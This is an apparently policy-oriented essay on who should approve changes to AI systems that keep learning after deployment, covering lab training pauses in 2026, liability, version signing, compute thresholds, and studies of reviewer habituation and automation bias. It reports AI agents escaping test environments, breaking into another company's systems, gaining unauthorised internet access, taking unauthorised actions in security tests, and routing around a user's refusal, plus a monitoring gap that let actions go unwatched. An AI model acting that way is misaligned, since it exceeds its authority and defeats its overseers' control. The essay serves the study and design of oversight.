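The developer usually knows the most about a system, because it holds the earlier versions, the training data and the test results, and employs people who can interpret them. But it also earns money by releasing updates. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees told top executives they were worried about how the company monitored its newest models during testing, and that the executives ignored them to meet release deadlines. Months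 later, the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

An operator, such as a bank or a retailer, knows its customers and what the system does for them. It is a good judge of mistakes that cost it money, but a poor one when a mistake saves it money, such as when a retailer's agent learns to reject valid refund claims.

A user knows her own preferences better than anyone else, so she is the natural person to approve a note about them. But she usually can't tell what new weights will do, and she may like an update that harms her, as many users liked GPT-4o's flattery.

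A regulator has legal power and no product to sell, but it gets most of its information from the company. It also has a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for approving a harmful update, while few people will hear about the patients whom a delayed update would have helped.

Who approves a change can reasonably depend on whom it affects. The user can approve notes that affect only her, the operator can approve a skill its agent will use with all its customers, and the developer can approve new weights for everyone. Where a change could seriously harm people who have no say in it, such as borrowers or patients, someone independent of the operator and developer should at least approve the change plan.

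An outside auditor could do that, but an auditor needs the company's cooperation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

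OpenAI's chief executive had promised evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi argues that these terms fall well short because the projects are brief, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI will still decide what to train and release, so under the definition used here, the assessors' findings can inform permission but the assessors don't grant it.

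Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A licence would give auditors some independence. They would have more if the regulator also assigned them to companies, since an auditor the developer chooses and pays can lose the contract by being strict.

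### How laboratories authorised their own training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to continue training their own models. These decisions concerned training before release, which is easier to manage than learning after deployment because the company schedules the training and no customer depends on the model while it changes. The decisions are still useful evidence of how developers behave when they grant themselves permission.

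In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

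When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it's a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A permission requirement for learning could use the same default, so that an update stays out of use if nobody reviews it in time.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, and training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI fixed them.

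Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had therefore decided for itself what needed fixing and when the repairs were good enough.

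While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument about the run's risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and doubts that one for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for a nuclear plant.

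*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI decides whether a training run can go ahead. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must reply to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause all the affected runs. This is better than leaving the decision to the training team, though everyone with a veto still works for the company that wants to release the model.

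Anthropic made similar decisions. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company stopped its high-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions in security tests. Anthropic added software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an update to the software. Approving one environment at a time let Anthropic continue the safer training without waiting for a decision on the rest.

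In November, Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones. Yet nothing obliged Anthropic to delay, and a developer can repeal a rule it wrote for itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that in February the company had dropped a commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors had made no such promise.

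Procedures like these would be hard to apply to a model that learns in use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) fills some of that gap by requiring a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public, but a model that kept learning from customers would be in the research and public stages at once.

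OpenAI also considers it responsible, at present, to train frontier models without live internet access. An agent that trained itself while working on customers' systems would usually break that rule. The developer could instead collect the agent's experience during use and train it later on isolated machines, which would also give the developer a natural point to review the new version.

### Liability when users do the teaching

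The developer can review new weights only if it produces them. In a system that learns separately for each customer, the customer's work produces them. Wilf-Townsend uses an example from insurance to show how this complicates liability. A developer takes effective precautions to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool, which gradually learns from this use to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent didn't intend this and may not have known how to prevent it.

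The companies that understand frontier models best currently also determine what the models can do, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use could separate this knowledge from control. Users would make lasting changes to powerful models without being able to test them, and developers could say, with some justification, that they didn't cause the result. He considers a case for holding each of the three parties liable but doesn't choose among them.

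Suppose the tool rejects 10% of applicants from one racial group and 15% from another. An agent who has handled 100 applications from each group would expect to see a gap of five percentage points, but with a standard error of 4.7 points, that gap could easily be due to chance. The software company could test the agent's copy on 5,000 invented applications from each group, which would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. Because the company is much better placed to discover the problem, a court or legislature could reasonably hold it liable if it sold a learning tool without running such tests. The agent should bear more of the liability if they ignored a warning or switched off the tests.

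The Mint column of October 2026 proposes a simpler division of responsibility, modelled on electricity. When electricity first reached homes, bad wiring shocked people and started fires, but the law came to hold the power company responsible only as far as the meter. Similarly, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once it had, the companies that deploy the model would be strictly liable for harm caused by what the model learned, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

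The analogy leaves out the developer's control over how its model learns. A household's wiring doesn't change the electricity, and the power company doesn't design the wiring, but an AI developer decides what its model can learn from, how strongly each experience counts and whether the customer can undo a lesson. The column's condition is also hard to meet, since even a little harmless training undid most of a model's refusals in experiments by Guo and colleagues. Under the column's rule, a developer would remain liable until it could show that its safeguards survive months of use.

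Strict liability gives deployers a reason to pay for a gate. Suppose an insurance agency's tool has a 2% chance each year of causing €1 million in valid claims, and a gate that costs €5,000 a year would halve this chance. The gate reduces the agency's expected payments from €20,000 to €10,000, so it's worth buying. But if the agency has only €100,000, it can't lose more than that. The gate then reduces its expected loss from €2,000 to €1,000, so the agency does better without it. Wilf-Townsend raises the same difficulty about users who modify a model for illegal purposes, since some will be hard to catch and others won't be able to pay. A legislature could require deployers to carry insurance, and insurers might then insist on a gate.

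### What each hosting arrangement lets others verify

A permission rule also has to work when a company would rather ignore it. What an outsider can verify depends largely on who runs the machine that holds the weights.

The basic tool is a version hash, which is a digest like that of CodeBot's commitment, but computed from the system's own files. Whoever grants permission signs the hash of the approved version, and the server checks both the hash and the signature before it loads anything. The hash has to cover adapters, saved skills and standing prompts as well as the main weights.

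| Check | Weights on the developer's servers | Weights on a customer's server | Open weights, which anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version hash | Identifies the version on any machine an inspector can examine | Does the same, but the customer controls the machine that reports it | Lets a willing user confirm that a download is the approved version |
| Signed updates | The server can refuse to load anything unsigned | Effective until the customer replaces the loading software | Users can ignore the signature |
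| Logs | Reliable if neither the model nor the training team can edit them | The customer may leave out or delete entries | Exist only if the user keeps them |
| Inspection | Covers many users through one company | Practical for a bank or hospital, but hardly for thousands of small firms | Possible only for users whom the regulator can identify |

Even when all four checks work, they establish only that the approved version is running, not that it behaves well. Signatures also need careful management. If the release software signs every new version automatically, a valid signature proves only that the release software ran. A signature also remains mathematically valid after the operator withdraws the version, so the server must check a list of withdrawn versions too.

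Enforcement is easiest when the developer hosts the weights, because the developer can then stop an update for every user at once. Outsiders mainly struggle to know whether the inspected machines are the ones that serve the public. Asking the chatbot questions won't settle this, since its answers vary even when the version stays the same. Unannounced inspections and legal protection for employees who report a hidden version would help. Goemans and colleagues list whistleblower protections among the AI rules that don't depend on evaluating models.

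A customer who runs the weights can show an inspector the approved version and still have an altered copy on another machine. Some processors support remote attestation, which means they can send an outsider a signed report of the software they have loaded. This can prove that a particular machine is running the approved version, but not that no other copy exists. The threat of losing a licence may be a stronger deterrent than the technology, especially for an organisation like a hospital, which has much more to lose by hiding an unapproved diagnostic model than an anonymous hobbyist does.

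Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw permission to train them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that rules for organisations also work badly with open-weight models and scattered developers, because responsibility is fragmented. A regulator can still control some uses. A bank that wants to make lending decisions with an altered open model needs the same approval as a bank that buys a model, so the rule can apply when the bank starts using the model, whoever trained it.

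### Why compute thresholds miss small updates

Some laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts the original developer's later training towards the total.

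Learning in use can change a model with far less. A common estimate of the number of operations in training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. If a company updates a model with 27 billion weights every night on a million tokens, each update takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The updates would need about 170,000 years to reach 10²⁵. A single one of them could still weaken the model's refusals.

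Wilf-Townsend expects computation to become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities once models can gain new ones through use, and suggests there may eventually be at least as many models as users. The Mint columnist worries about small models that become expert in one field. A hospital's model, for instance, might learn which treatments could kill a patient without anyone noticing, and still be far too small to meet any threshold. This remains speculative.

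A threshold low enough to catch nightly updates would also catch students' projects. A regulator could keep the threshold for deciding which developers must have a gate, and use other tests, such as how many people a change affects, for deciding which updates must pass through it. Rules about how a company behaves before release have a similar gap, as Wilf-Townsend notes, because users may make the important changes afterwards. He mentions the possibility of regulating how developers allow their models to change.

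### Detecting training from the hardware

A regulator that can't rely on a company's account of its updates might try to detect training from activity on the company's chips. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights. Training adds a backward pass that calculates how to adjust each weight, and then writes the new values to memory. In a large run, thousands of chips also exchange these adjustments, which produces recognisable patterns of network traffic and power use.

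Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes an inspection scheme for large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody could secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

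Checking permission to learn would be simpler in that inspectors could compare a snapshot's hash with the list of approved versions instead of reconstructing the training. But Shavit designed the scheme for training runs that need many chips. Someone can train a small adapter on a single machine that nobody tracks, and tracking every gaming computer would be unreasonable.

The patterns are also less distinctive for small updates. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which looks like ordinary use, and a brief adjustment of the weights could be hard to pick out of a busy data centre's traffic. Goemans and colleagues raise a related doubt about using unusual computing patterns to detect misuse, since heavy use may not stand out. This kind of monitoring can't detect learning through stored memory, because when CodeBot saves a note about skipping security checks, the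 chips do the same kind of work as when it answers a question.

### Models built to resist retraining

Once developers release a model's weights, they can't withhold permission to retrain it, but they can try to make the model itself hard to retrain in certain ways. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its method kept safeguards in place through hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al.) re-examined this method and another. It found that small changes to the test conditions could make the protection fail, and warned that such safeguards can easily appear more durable than they are.

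Leaving dangerous material out of the original training has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt. A learning system with a searchable memory could therefore regain some of what its developer had left out without changing its weights.

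These methods suit a short list of dangerous subjects. They wouldn't stop an AI health adviser from learning to flatter its patients, because flattery requires no forbidden knowledge. A model that resisted all retraining would be safer in this respect, but useless to a customer who wanted it to learn.

### The privacy cost of monitoring individual copies

Some ways of monitoring individual copies expose more of users' information than others. Goemans and colleagues describe several ways for cloud companies to look for misuse, all with legal or practical difficulties. One is a requirement to verify customers' identities, which critics have called incompatible with privacy law. Another is to scan activity automatically and keep logs only when a very precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse. Using this method on customers who run their own models on rented machines may require new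 confidential computing techniques, which process data without exposing it to the cloud company.

The filter's precision matters a great deal because harmful changes are probably rare. Suppose that 100 of a million personal copies have learned something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would lead reviewers to open the records of about 10,000 innocent people to find 90 harmful copies. A stricter monitor that wrongly flagged only 0.01% would reduce the number of innocent people affected to about 100. Many users would prefer it even if it found only 60 of the harmful copies. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, so that reviewers look at logs only when, for example, suspicious content coincides with a spike in computation.

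An operator can often avoid reading the records by testing the copy. Software could switch off learning, put a fixed set of questions to each copy and report only the score, so that no employee sees the user's notes or the answers. This would show whether a copy had stopped refusing dangerous requests. Reviewers would still need the notes to find out why, but they could ask the user for permission first, or restore the tested version and let the user decide what to teach it again.

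## Checking whether approval gives real control

An operator can have a gate, a signature for every update and a manager with the power to refuse, and still be no safer than it would be without them. The worry is that a gate may lower people's vigilance by more than it lowers the risk. Suppose that, without a gate, users and monitoring staff catch a share *m* of harmful updates before they do serious damage. A gate catches a share *c*. But the people downstream now assume that someone has checked, so they catch only a smaller share *m*′ of whatever gets past it. The gate makes matters worse if

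(1 − *c*)(1 − *m*′) > 1 − *m*.

For example, if *m* = 60%, *m*′ = 40% and *c* = 30%, 42% of harmful updates do serious damage with a gate, compared with 40% without one.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, measured such a loss of vigilance. They asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, and others received pictures that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot made no mistakes in the first 240 pictures and then missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

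In the formula's terms, *m* is 84% and *m*′ is 66%, so an earlier check would have to catch about 53% of defects to make up for the lost attention. The robot caught 95%, so the extra check was worthwhile. A much weaker check might not be, although people probably relax less when they know the earlier check is poor. The danger is greatest when people think a check is better than it is.

A gate can also encourage an operator to take more risks. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security, which leads agencies to go ahead with faulty algorithms and shifts the blame for any harm to front-line staff. If an operator submits twice as many risky updates because it has a gate, the gate must stop half of them just to keep the number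 released from rising.

Approval can fail to give real control in four ways. Reviewers may approve out of habit, or they may not understand what they are approving. The system's behaviour may change through a process that doesn't require approval. People may also treat an old approval as proof that the system is safe today.

### Approval by habit

The best figures on habitual approval are for actions rather than learning. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before running certain commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

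Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

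Anthropic published these results when it made the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look weak. The testers also weren't risking their own code. But even if real users rejected such commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

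Frequent approval can also be part of a sensible way of working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. An assessor who looked only at approvals would miss the interruptions.

### Approval without understanding

Some requests don't include enough information for even a careful reviewer to judge them. In 31 of the incident reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One request was to run an installation script called "setup.py", which could contain any code despite its routine name.

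A reviewer of new weights is in a worse position because she has to rely on test scores and perhaps on software that recommends approval. People tend to accept such recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

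The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a real hospital. But the radiologists could check the suggestions against mammograms they knew how to read, while someone who approves new weights based on a score has much less to check it against. Explanations may not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that giving reasons for an algorithm's advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

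An operator can reduce the problem by having the reviewer record her own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives some support for this. Second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors when they could see what the first inspectors had marked, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they couldn't.

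### Other routes and old approvals

Even when reviewers do their work well, the system may change through a route the gate doesn't cover, such as stored memory. Refusing a request may even lead an agent to try another route. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Similarly, a learning agent that can't save a new skill might put the lesson in a project file instead. Whenever reviewers refuse a request, the operator should therefore search everywhere the agent can write.

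People may also keep trusting an old approval after small losses have accumulated or the system's users have changed. Software can make a similar mistake. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session, such as the user's approval of a similar action, as consent to the new one.

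Earlier decisions may also make people less careful about later ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond their instructions, such as reading their private messages. One group decided on every action as it came up and approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a rule for each kind of action: always allow it, never allow it, or ask. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, though they felt as much in control as the first group.

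This should worry anyone who relies on a change plan, because people who have agreed on rules may assume that the rules make further checking unnecessary. The comparison isn't exact, since members of the second group saw only the requests their own rules returned to them, and Yan added some members after the initial random assignment. The study was also small, its participants had no professional software background, and most had postponed the decision instead of making it in advance.

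A good track record can have the same effect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers who were told that 3% of drafts contained errors, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Reviewers who knew the true rate looked something up every time. These reviewers appear to have been language models, so the result applies more directly to automated gates than to human ones.

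### From approving actions to approving learning

Reviewing a learned change is different from approving a command. Command requests interrupt people during other work, perhaps dozens of times a day, while an operator can collect learned updates and give a dedicated reviewer an hour or a day for each. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to act, so people do push back when requests are larger and less frequent. Some may have wanted a different plan, though, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

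In other respects, a learned change is harder to judge. The effects of a command often appear within minutes, whereas a bad lesson may do no visible harm for months, so reviewers rarely find out they were wrong to approve it. The 13.6% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often reviewers would catch bad changes if learning required approval. It is probably a better guide for an agent that interrupts its user to ask "May I remember this?", since that is much the same kind of request.

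Code review is a closer comparison because it concerns lasting changes and reviewers can take their time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period.

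The agents may have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, but they think habit is the more likely explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval was still far from automatic, since even at the end the reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes the first time they saw them (many other reviews only left comments). This suggests that review by competent people can slowly weaken but still be of some use.

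Using software to apply a fixed test avoids reviewer fatigue. But if no person reviews individual updates, nobody may think to re-examine the test after the system has changed.

### What an imperfect gate still provides

Even an approval gate that misses most faults records what changed and who approved it, and keeps an earlier version to return to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem before they approve. A second check can also help even when it makes people less vigilant. In Cymek's experiment, pairs of inspectors found more targets than people working alone, although the second inspector searched for less time.

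This is a good reply, but it is partly an argument for better record-keeping. An operator could log every update and save old versions automatically without asking anyone's permission. Approval adds a person who has to answer for the decision, which is valuable only if that person could have decided otherwise. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need.

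A clerk who must approve 400 updates a day can be blamed for a bad one but has almost no control over it. The record should therefore also name the manager who set the workload. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's justification.

A record of the change, the name of a responsible person and a saved earlier version are enough when somebody will notice the harm quickly, the operator can undo it, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. If a retailer's agent gives customers the wrong delivery deadline, complaints arrive within days and an employee can restore the old answer. These safeguards aren't enough for a health adviser that learns to reassure people with chest pain, because patients may like the answers and may die before anyone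 corrects them. In that case, the approval process has to catch the fault before the change takes effect, and the operator needs evidence that it does.

### Signs of an empty approval process

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already treats some approvals as if no person had taken part. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who "rubber-stamps" software's rejections of low-scoring job applicants, and it classes those rejections as solely automated decisions. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier ICO position that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. An assessor can look for similar signs in the people who approve an AI system's learning.

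The refusal rate is the easiest to obtain, but by itself it is weak evidence of how well a reviewer judges updates. If 2% of updates are bad, a perfect reviewer has the same refusal rate as someone who refuses 2% of updates at random. A reviewer who catches half of the bad updates has a 13% chance of refusing none of the next 200. The reasons for refusals are more useful. ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, tells organisations to log the reasons whenever a reviewer overrides a system. If every refusal in a year concerned missing paperwork, the assessor should ask whether anyone is judging how the updates behave.

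Time per review can reveal an impossible workload. Two reviewers with seven hours each have less than three minutes per update if they receive 300 a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that institutions in this position keep approving at the usual rate and appear to function normally, although nobody is examining much. But a long review isn't proof of care. In the code-review study, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes spent longer in a queue, while the number of comments fell. The students who followed the robot uncovered almost all of every circuit board but still noticed less.

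The assessor can estimate how much change has bypassed approval by rebuilding the system from its approved parts. Suppose 80 of the system's answers to 1,000 fixed questions have changed since the last full assessment. She takes the version from that assessment, applies only the updates that reviewers have approved since, and asks the questions again. If this reproduces 50 of the changes, the other 30, or 37.5%, came from somewhere else, such as stored notes or a document index. She has to ask each question several times because some answers vary by chance. She should also check whether the 30 unexplained changes matter more than the ones she reproduced.

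A rollback drill tests whether staff can restore an earlier version of the system. The assessor picks a version without warning and asks the staff on duty to restore it on a test copy. She times them and repeats the tests that version originally passed. If the scores don't match the log, the backup may be incomplete, or the restored version may be using notes the system saved later. In Xie's experiment, a second promotion overwrote the saved copy. A drill can expose this kind of fault before anyone needs the backup.

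When these checks reveal lax reviewing, the operator can change who reviews and how much. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers also regularly practice the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill they need to judge it.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

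None of those checks measures how many harmful updates the gate stops. To measure that, the assessor needs updates whose faults she already knows. Airports use software that similarly inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and the ICO's guidance lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to test human reviewers.

The assessor could plant flawed updates in the real queue, such as a skill that issues refunds without checking the order, or an adapter that does well overall but badly for one group of patients. Reviewers shouldn't know which updates she has planted, and separate software must keep those updates out of use even if reviewers approve them. Anthropic's study ensured that no dangerous command could run by changing only the text that testers saw.

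The choice of faults affects the result. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Seven errors went undetected by every reviewer, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had removed information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the planted errors became more blatant. Both studies tested AI reviewers, but human reviewers probably also find it harder to notice a missing test than a bad score. The assessor should therefore include omissions and subtle faults, and report the results for each kind separately.

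Suppose that reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, which is a catch rate of 70%. With so few faults, luck could account for much of the result. The Wilson method gives a range of plausible true rates. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of faults and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 14 out of 20, this is (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%.

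The lower limit is just below 49%, the break-even rate in the earlier example of a four-week review. A gate that caught 49% of faults would, by luck, catch 14 or more out of 20 about 5% of the time, so the test barely shows that the gate is worth having. In the four-week example, a gate with the lowest catch rate in the range would add about 4 errors per update, and one with the highest would prevent about 144. If the gate also refuses 5% of good updates, the break-even rate rises to 65%, which is well inside the range.

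A larger test narrows the range, as these results show for the same measured rate of 70%.

| Planted faults | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 40 | 28 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

Testing with 40 faults would be enough to exclude 49% from the range, but excluding 65% would take about 400. These intervals assume that each fault tests the gate independently. If one reviewer handled all 20 faults, or if 15 of the faults were versions of the same mistake, the uncertainty would be larger. The average can also hide a serious weakness, for example if the reviewers caught all ten blatant faults but only four of the ten subtle ones. The interval for subtle faults would then run from 17% to 69%, and these faults may matter most if automated tests have already removed the blatant ones.

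Planting many faults also changes what the test measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, a known problem in baggage screening and in mammography, where only three to five cases in a thousand are cancers. If the assessor mixes 20 faults with 80 real updates, at least a fifth of the queue is faulty, so reviewers will probably be more alert than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high. To keep planted faults to 2% of the queue, she needs 980 real updates for the 20 faults.

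A company that produces a thousand updates a month can easily test its reviewers by planting faults in some updates. It could make this a permanent practice, which would also help to keep the reviewers alert. A company that produces one update a month would need more than 80 years to reach a thousand. It should instead run a separate exercise on invented updates, with enough planted faults to give a useful confidence interval for the share that reviewers catch, and assume that they catch a smaller share in ordinary work.
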